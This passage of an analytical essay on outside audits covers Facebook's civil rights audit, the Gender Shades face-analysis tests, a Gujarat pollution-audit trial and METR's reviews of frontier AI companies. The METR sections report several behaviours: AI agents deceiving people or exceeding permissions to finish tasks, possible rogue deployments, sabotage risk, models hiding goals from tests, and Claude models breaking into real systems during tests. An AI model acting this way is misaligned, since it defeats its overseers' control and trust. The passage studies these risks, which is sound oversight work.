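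On advertising, the audit tracked a change that resulted from lawsuits. In March 2019 Facebook settled several discrimination cases and agreed that advertisers offering housing, jobs or credit could no longer choose their audience by age, sex or postcode. By December it had made the restrictions compulsory in all its advertising tools. It also promised a public library of job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. But Facebook's own algorithms decide which people in the chosen audience see an advertisement, and a study by Northeastern University and the nonprofit Upturn suggested that the results might still be biased. The auditors thought Facebook was moving too slowly on this.

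Fourth, the auditors recommended that Facebook appoint a senior civil rights executive with a proper team and the power to hold back a product. Facebook created the post, at vice-president level, and let the holder build a team over time. The auditors wanted the reviews to be compulsory for all products, but Facebook did not require this. They also wanted every team that built an algorithm to follow guidance on bias, but Facebook's checks were voluntary and not yet open to all teams.

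Murphy and Cacace ultimately concluded that Facebook had made real progress but that its approach to civil rights remained "too reactive and piecemeal". They were angriest about its decision in May 2020 to leave up three posts by President Trump. They believed two of the posts discouraged voting and the third spread hateful or violent speech, and they had told Facebook that all three clearly broke its rules. They feared the decision would undo much of what they had achieved on voting.

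In *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020), Facebook thanked the auditors for their candour and said that it "won't make every change they call for". Of the three audits, Facebook's had the harshest published verdict and gave outsiders the most say over the questions. The link may be a coincidence, since there are only three cases and Facebook was also in much more trouble than the other two companies.

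### What lasted at Facebook

After July 2020 the company reported its own progress on the audit's recommendations. Meta (2021), formerly Facebook, counted 117 recommendations and actions in the audit and said it had implemented 65. Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended* reported that another 42 were in progress or ongoing, that Meta had declined to take further action on two, and that it had not committed to some of the changes on algorithmic bias. Meta (2023) announced in March that 97 of the 117 had "either been implemented or represent ongoing work".

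The 2023 figure combines finished and unfinished work, so it is not directly comparable with the 2021 figure of 65. Counted in a similar way, the 2021 total would have been 107. Meta may have sorted the items differently in the two years, and some ongoing work, such as consulting experts on bias, has no natural end. But Meta chose how to count, and readers cannot tell from the 2023 figure how many recommendations it had completed since 2021.

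Roy Austin, the new vice-president for civil rights, arrived in January 2021 and had a team of nine by November. In *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed the progress but warned that an audit alone would not fix anything. It called on Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to give Austin full authority and resources.

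Some arrangements the auditors had praised did not last. They had described Facebook's Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products, as "full-time, permanent". Meta disbanded it in September 2022, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). According to Platformer's *Meta just killed its diversity, equity and inclusion program*, Meta also eliminated its diversity team in January 2025 and gave its chief diversity officer a different job. The auditors had counted her promotion among the audit's successes.

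Austin announced his departure the same week (Axios, 2025). Law360's *Meta Civil Rights Atty To Exit Amid Corporate Policy Changes* links the timing to the diversity cuts and to the end of Meta's third-party fact-checking. The auditors had objected in 2020 that politicians were exempt from that fact-checking.

The limits on advertising had a firmer basis than any of these because they came from a legal settlement. The settlement also allowed the groups that had sued to test Facebook's advertising system themselves, so they did not have to rely on the company's own count.

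## Two measured tests of whether outside audit changes behaviour

Nobody knows what Facebook would have done without its civil rights auditors, or DeepMind Health without its panel. Finding out would require measuring companies' conduct before and after an outside check and comparing it with that of similar companies that nobody checked. Two groups of researchers have come close, one by testing commercial face-analysis software in 2017 and again in 2018, and the other by running a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Neither studied a voluntary panel. The first group didn't need the companies' permission, and the law required the Gujarat factories to accept an audit.

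### Gender Shades

In 2017 several technology companies sold software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the versions sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii (Face++). None of the three companies' documentation gave accuracy figures from the usual tests, and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

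The usual tests would not have revealed much anyway, because about 80% and 86% of the people in the two collections of test photographs that Buolamwini and Gebru examined had lighter skin. Software could fail badly on everyone else and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist placed each politician on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker".

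They ran the portraits through all three products in April and May 2017. The table shows how often each product got the person's sex wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

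Two of the products came close to the 50% error rate of random guessing when the person was a darker-skinned woman. These women made up about a fifth of the collection but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes.

Bad photographs could have caused some of this, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and the politicians' skin ranged from very light to very dark. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The portraits were also posed, with the politicians facing the camera, so the products would probably have done worse on ordinary snapshots.

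Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division at the time, and Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate. That would be a serious conflict of interest in an audit of confidential material, but it matters much less here because the researchers offered the photographs to others, who could repeat the test on the publicly available products.

### The second test

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same photographs through the three companies' software in August 2018, about 15 months after the first test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, apparently counting from its publication. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. None of these rates had started above 34.7%, so each fell by at least half. Overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

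Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. In August 2018, these two companies did about as badly as the other three had in the spring of 2017.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Later writers have often assumed that the audit caused the companies' response. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), for instance, says that outside scrutiny in this case "led to fairer AI systems". A more careful commentary on the follow-up study in Communications of the ACM points out that the study "does not prove" this.

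The main rival explanation is that face analysis was improving quickly, so the three companies might have released better versions anyway. The results for Amazon and Kairos are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have improved about as much as the others without being audited. The researchers also chose which companies to name, and the comparison covers only five. But after the audit, Microsoft published a blog post explaining how it had changed its training data and testing to make the software work comparably for different skin tones and genders. This shows that the improvement was deliberate, though Microsoft might have been planning it already.

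A third test makes the audit's influence easier to believe. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and another company, Clarifai, on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. By then the second study had publicly criticised Amazon, and Amazon had released a new version. The difference between the best and worst groups in accuracy at telling men from women was 0.5 percentage points for Amazon, 0.25 for Microsoft and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no audit had named.

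Both times, companies improved after researchers named them, while companies that nobody had named still had the old problem. General progress explains this difference poorly. Amazon's results from 2018 and 2019 are not strictly comparable, since photographs of celebrities are common online and may be easier for software that has seen many of them in training. But Clarifai's software correctly named 95% of the celebrities in the test and still had trouble identifying the sex of the darker-skinned women.

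A more cynical explanation is that the companies fixed only what the audit tested. They could have obtained the politicians' portraits and adjusted their software until it got those right. The celebrity test rules that out, because Microsoft's software did just as well on new faces. But it gives some support to a subtler version, in which the companies fixed the task that had embarrassed them and neglected the others. When the software had to guess a celebrity's age to within eight years, Microsoft and Amazon were both about 29 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group they did best on. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

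This evidence is weaker than the evidence on gender. No one had measured the gaps in age-guessing before the first audit, so we can't tell whether the companies had ignored them or reduced them. Clarifai had never been under pressure from an audit, yet its gap on age was only 11 points, though its guesses were poor for everyone. Neglect is still plausible, because a company with limited time will work first on the fault that is in the newspapers.

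It's also doubtful whether the improvement was worth having. Raji and colleagues, two of whom had carried out the original audit, warn that sorting faces into male and female can harm transgender and non-binary people whether or not the software gets the answer "right", and that auditing its accuracy can make the task seem acceptable. A report on error rates has no obvious place for an auditor to say that a product shouldn't be built, whereas Axon's ethics board could tell the company not to build face matching at all.

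### What became of the products

These error rates describe software from 2017 to 2019, and at least three of the six companies later withdrew or restricted theirs. In June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. The same week, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to American police forces until there was a national law. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would retire its features for estimating a person's gender and age.

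The audits had given campaigners good evidence, but the decisions of 2020 came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so three academic papers do not deserve most of the credit for them.

For developers of today's AI models, the studies suggest that outsiders can get a company to fix a product fairly quickly without its cooperation. But the conditions were favourable because the fault was easy to express as a number, anyone could buy the product, and the companies had rivals who might look better. None of this helps much with a company's internal procedures. Raji and colleagues make a similar point, and cite studies from Australia and Malaysia in which businesses paid more of their taxes after auditors examined both their accounts and how they prepared them. To do the equivalent at an AI company, auditors need access to its internal procedures.

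### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Auditors who gain access to a company are usually paid by it, as the auditors of pymetrics and HireVue were. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat is one of India's main industrial states and had some of the country's most polluted rivers. Since 1996 its High Court had required factories with a high potential for pollution to be audited every year. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

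As precautions, the rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, and those that disclosed a price paid about $480 on average. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them.

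The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By lot, they put 233 factories under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was the same for every factory, about $900, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
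3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old rules. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution under both systems.

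### Fewer false reports

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for soot and other fine particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Readings in that band would pass without looking suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

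The new rules cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But some cheating continued. For fine particles, 39% of the auditors' figures still fell in the convenient band, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

In the second year of the Gujarat trial, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. The terms of the job made a large difference to what the same firms reported, so the result was not simply due to the trial attracting more honest auditors. This is perhaps the most useful finding for anyone designing a review panel, because people tend to defend a panel by pointing to the integrity of its members.

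### Less pollution, at the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at most of the factories in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% fall covering both air and water pollution. But Duflo and colleagues found a clear fall only in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

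The average fall also depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those factories had bad records and other samples from the same sites were also far above average.

The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or had its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Owners seem to have reduced pollution where an honest report was likely to cost them a lot of money, and otherwise carried on as before.

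A voluntary panel has no regulator behind it, but it can make a company's faults public and hope that customers, employees or politicians respond. J-PAL describes a later programme in the neighbouring state of Maharashtra that publishes a star rating for each large factory. In the pilot, publishing the rating seemed to make the regulator more likely to send the factory a notice with legal force, so part of the effect of publicity came through an authority with the power to punish.

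Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The regulator approved a permanent version of the rules in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom.

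### Choosing and paying the auditor

The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, and it doesn't establish that a company must never pay its own reviewers. J-PAL reports that factories pay a fixed price for their audits under the permanent scheme. The scheme kept the principle that a factory can't shop around for a lenient auditor or bargain over the fee.

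There are some hints about the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution jumped at the factories under the new rules just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else that January could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors at factories under the old rules reported more accurately after the engineers had made a surprise visit to one of the auditors' clients.

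The researchers think each change depended on the others. If auditors get a higher fee and nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If someone checks the work but factories still choose the auditor, a reputation for leniency brings auditors business. If auditors are assigned at random but paid too little, they still have a reason to skip the sampling. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher pay reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This fits the DeepMind Health panel's view that a fee from the company was acceptable only with fixed terms and a more independent way of choosing members.

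Credit ratings provide more evidence that business interests affect judgment. Most rating agencies earn their money from the companies whose debt they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between one such agency and one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results are more hopeful, since better incentives got the same firms to report much more truthfully. But those auditors were measuring things like soot in a chimney, which a second person could measure again. Parts of an AI review could be checked in the same way. For example, a second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on a model's safeguards and publish any differences. Other parts, such as whether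 managers took a warning seriously enough, are matters of judgment, and a second reviewer's disagreement would not necessarily show that the first had been dishonest.

Random assignment would also be harder with AI companies. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar factories, whereas there are only a few frontier AI companies and not many people qualified to examine them. Auditors also need time to learn how such a company works. Financial auditors have the same problem, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. A small market might help, because an auditor with few competitors has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without a regulator, given the recent history of American finance.

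### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare AI developers that had an outside review with similar developers that had none. The closest thing to a measured response comes from government testers. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then addressed them. When a company fixes a specific fault soon after a tester reports it, the tester probably deserves some credit, though the company might have found the fault later by itself. We also can't tell from such cases whether the company became more careful in general.

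Repeated public scoring has a less encouraging record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an outside assessment of how much the main AI companies disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The average can change because the companies or the questions have changed, and disclosure is only one part of good conduct. Still, the 17-point fall is some evidence that annual scoring does not reliably make companies more open.

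Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all came in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The index attributes this to their shared reason to avoid the bottom and how little they would gain from coming top. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and dealt with the assessors at length scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much work a company puts into the assessment. The makers of face-analysis software had faced a much simpler and more embarrassing measure, a single number showing that their product failed on Black women's faces.

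Other researchers are building ways to detect changes in companies' models and policies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) observes that most follow-up audits just repeat a one-off test later, and presents a system that keeps testing how language models handle contested social subjects. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines the frameworks for managing catastrophic risks that twelve AI developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It compares changes in the text with each developer's own account of what it changed, to find undisclosed revisions.

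The same method could show whether a company keeps the promises it makes after a critical review, but not whether the review was the reason. To test that, the company would have to choose at random which of its products outsiders examine first, then let someone look for faults in all of them.

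## METR's reviews of frontier AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Unlike Gujarat's auditors under the old rules, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, takes no money from the companies it reviews. But it needs their permission to see anything confidential, and METR has been unusually frank about how that dependence affected its reviews.

According to METR's *Updates*, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming independent. At first it mostly tested what models could do. From 2025 it also reviewed companies' written arguments that their models were safe enough, and in early 2026 it assessed four companies at once.

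### Donations, free tokens and friendships

METR is funded mostly by donations, including from the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI, and earns a little from advising the European AI Office. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. Unlike DeepMind Health's panel, METR can therefore continue to fund its work if it falls out with a company.

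The companies give METR free use of their models, measured in tokens, the small units of text by which they charge customers. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that cut off access would disrupt METR's other work as well as the company's own review.

METR's personal ties have drawn more criticism than its tokens. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the standard for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in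 its reports. Its mission could also bias it against reassuring findings, because METR exists as a result of its founders' and donors' concern that humanity might lose control of AI.

METR accepts a good deal of secrecy in exchange for access. Under its partly published rules, staff must base any comment on an AI developer strictly on public information. Staff may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official statements they should avoid claiming, for example, that no company has a model that can do a particular task. DeepMind's reviewers had instead chosen to keep their freedom to speak.

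### The pilot sabotage report, October 2025

METR's first full review of a company's safety argument concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means the models acting on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that help cause a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks.

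METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR saw from 20 August onwards. Anthropic supplied the uncut report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

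METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew of every unusual feature that might make the model more capable. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

To check companies' written answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. This was a good design because a company would find it hard to coordinate a false story with people who did not know its official answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is limited evidence.

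METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it relied on Anthropic's word that no whistleblower had reported a breach of the company's policy on sabotage risks. The computation estimates mattered because they helped to rule out a sudden jump in ability. METR saw them, but they were withheld from the public, and METR thought this was one of the few redactions that were material to its assessment.

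METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion and with its assessment of all nine routes to sabotage it had considered, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three general claims behind that conclusion. Its main doubt was that a model might have bad motives that did not show up in its written reasoning. It also thought Anthropic had been too sure that Opus 4 was not recognising when it was being tested. These doubts "slightly reduced" METR's confidence. It gave no probability for the risk, which it described as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body of the review.

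Because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. Both sides understood informally that the review was to protect secrets, not to approve the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. METR also gave readers an outside opinion on the cuts to Anthropic's own report, publicly judging them small, accurately marked and justified on balance.

### A wrong answer on the checklist

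The review led to one substantive correction, about the reasoning that models write before they answer. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable, which makes it less useful as evidence. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible pressure of this kind in training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible.

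Anthropic revised parts of its report and later explained publicly how it had dealt with such pressures in three of its models. There is a strong link to METR's review, because METR asked a specific question that led the company to investigate and change its answer. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, so reviewers have reason to ask for the evidence behind assurances even when they trust the person giving them.

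METR also persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of what it had redacted about the models' growth in ability. Between drafts, the number of significant criticisms in the review fell from six to three, and the number of minor ones from 17 to nine. Some of the later criticisms were new, so the decrease does not show how many problems Anthropic fixed.

### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

METR repeated the exercise with a newer model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It received the uncut report, including five passages missing from the public version, and another draft by the internal stress-testing team. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR's account of the process describes messages and comments on a shared document but mentions no interviews with staff, so METR relied more on Anthropic's written statements than it had planned to in 2025.

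Some of the private answers removed a criticism, and METR marked those places "Issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers can see where this happened, but they have to trust that the unpublished answers were good. In one private answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment in its report had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the others.

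METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model would very probably be unable to hide bad goals from the company's tests, and it thought the report did little to establish the limits of the model's abilities. The main evidence for those limits was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately believed that Opus 4.6 could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. Three had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, since Anthropic had apparently gone back only to the people who gave alarming answers.

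METR also says in the review that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This evidence is reasonable to consider, but it exists only after a release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first draft, and METR then withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what the company changed and why. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic explained how dangerous goals might arise in one stage of training but not in other stages that could also produce them. It had also asked for testable claims about the model's abilities.

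METR's comments clearly led to these revisions, but the revisions changed only the argument for the model's safety, which a company can improve without making the model any safer. METR went further by also recommending changes in conduct, such as extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. Its list of differences between the two versions covers only changes to the text.

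Anthropic had more power over this review than over the first. It could veto publication as well as remove sensitive information, but it used its powers only to have one minor criticism reworded to reveal less about the model's training. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit companies to redactions.

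In May METR was harsher about a different part of Anthropic's case, the claim that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the low rating but finds that Anthropic's report does not adequately support it. As in March, the review had two versions, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the revised one.

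### The four-company pilot

All these reviews began with a document Anthropic had written. METR wanted to build its own assessment, covering whole companies and repeated at intervals. Its *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into a public, industry-wide assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms, which differ in several ways from those of the earlier panels and boards.

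| Subject | Terms of the pilot |
|---|---|
| Appointment | METR ran the exercise, and each company chose whether to join |
| Access | The company's most capable internal model, with its unedited reasoning, plus private information on the model's abilities, its use and monitoring inside the company, and the pace of progress |
| Reports | A private report for each company, then one public report by METR |
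| Cuts | A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself |
| Control over conclusions | None; companies received a draft one week before publication, for information and not for approval |
| Leaving | At any point before a company approved the release of its private information, without any public notice |

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

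METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states flatly that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. It expected the danger of rogue deployments to grow substantially within months.

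METR had stronger evidence for these findings than for those of 2025 because it could test the internal models itself, and one of its researchers had spent three weeks working inside Anthropic. It still had to trust much of what the companies said about their monitoring, as well as their statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. It learned of some incidents only because companies chose to report them.

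### Leaving silently, and staying on good terms

The pilot's weakest term is the option to leave silently. The companies agreed to the release of private information after METR had prepared their private reports, so a company could apparently read METR's opinion of it and then withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth left because it disliked what it read. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the public report will make the industry look safer than it is.

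There is still a case for letting companies withdraw privately. No company had done this before, and METR had no legal power to make any of them join. Some might have refused if they could only withdraw publicly. A later round could name the participants at the start but let them leave without giving a reason, which would keep most of the reassurance that private withdrawal offered.

METR itself described these weaknesses in a long footnote, where it admitted that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A month later, in a progress report for donors, it called the same pilot "the most rigorous independent assessment" of catastrophic AI risk to date. Both descriptions may well be true, since there was little to compare the pilot with.

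The footnote also says that METR's work depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected the result. This was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slow to contest redactions. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were cut without any note to the reader, because METR flagged a cut only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

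Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary care, and METR stands by its conclusions. Avoiding comparisons between companies probably weakened the report more. Publishing error rates side by side had put pressure on the makers of face-analysis software, but METR's report doesn't rank the four companies it covers, so none of them has much reason to fear looking worst. METR may have had no choice, since a company that expected to come last could have withdrawn. METR relies on donations, so it has no fee to lose, but a company can still refuse to cooperate the next year.

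### Anthropic's July risk claim

Anthropic's next risk report covered the period to July 2026 and ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by an outside reader, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on Anthropic for nearly all the evidence about its tests, its monitoring and the incidents it had found. Anthropic could again veto publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts. METR changed some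 wording after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess agreed that the risk had been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. If METR was right, the models' limited capabilities were the strongest support for the low rating, and also the support most likely to weaken with each new model.

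Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the most useful kind of statement a reviewer bound by secrecy can write, because readers learn that the withheld evidence made the company look worse, even though they don't learn what it was.

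It also counts in Anthropic's favour that it let this through in October, when it could have vetoed it. That veto came from an agreement that predated the wider access Anthropic announced that month. The terms did not improve steadily, though. The pilot gave companies no right to approve METR's text, but in September Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft of a short summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, as METR (2026) disclosed. METR approved the final wording, but a right to edit is closer to editorial control than to redaction. In November, Anthropic had only a right to redact, and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

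In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that anyone can yet "audit" or "verify" a company's claims about losing control of AI. She argues that companies do not make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. This helps explain why METR could keep agreeing with Anthropic's ratings while criticising the evidence for them. Its agreement was partly an expert judgment about what models of that period could do, and another expert could have read the same report and disagreed.

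### The fourth break-in

Little in the public record links the four-company pilot to changes at Google, Meta or OpenAI. METR's June progress report lists no such changes, though METR had good reason to tell donors about them. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" is also weak evidence of METR's influence. METR had criticised the company's earlier reasoning, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable, which could explain the change by itself.

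Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic announced three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found the fourth incident there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

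By Anthropic's own account, it found the missing transcripts because an outsider, METR, was about to read them. Anthropic might have found them later without METR, but the review had this effect without METR having to detect anything.

The fourth incident, a break-in during a private test in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that METR reviewed in March. METR's confidence at the time of the review rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The break-in does not contradict that record, since it happened in a private test, but a reviewer would have wanted to know about it, and Anthropic did not find it until five months after the review. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that it would be more convincing when it said it had found none.

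## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before the autumn of 2026, METR mostly judged AI companies using material the companies chose to send, apart from short visits such as the three weeks one of its researchers spent at Anthropic. Then Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and in October Anthropic gave six METR staff a place to work. When METR published a large assessment of Anthropic in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

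### The promises of September

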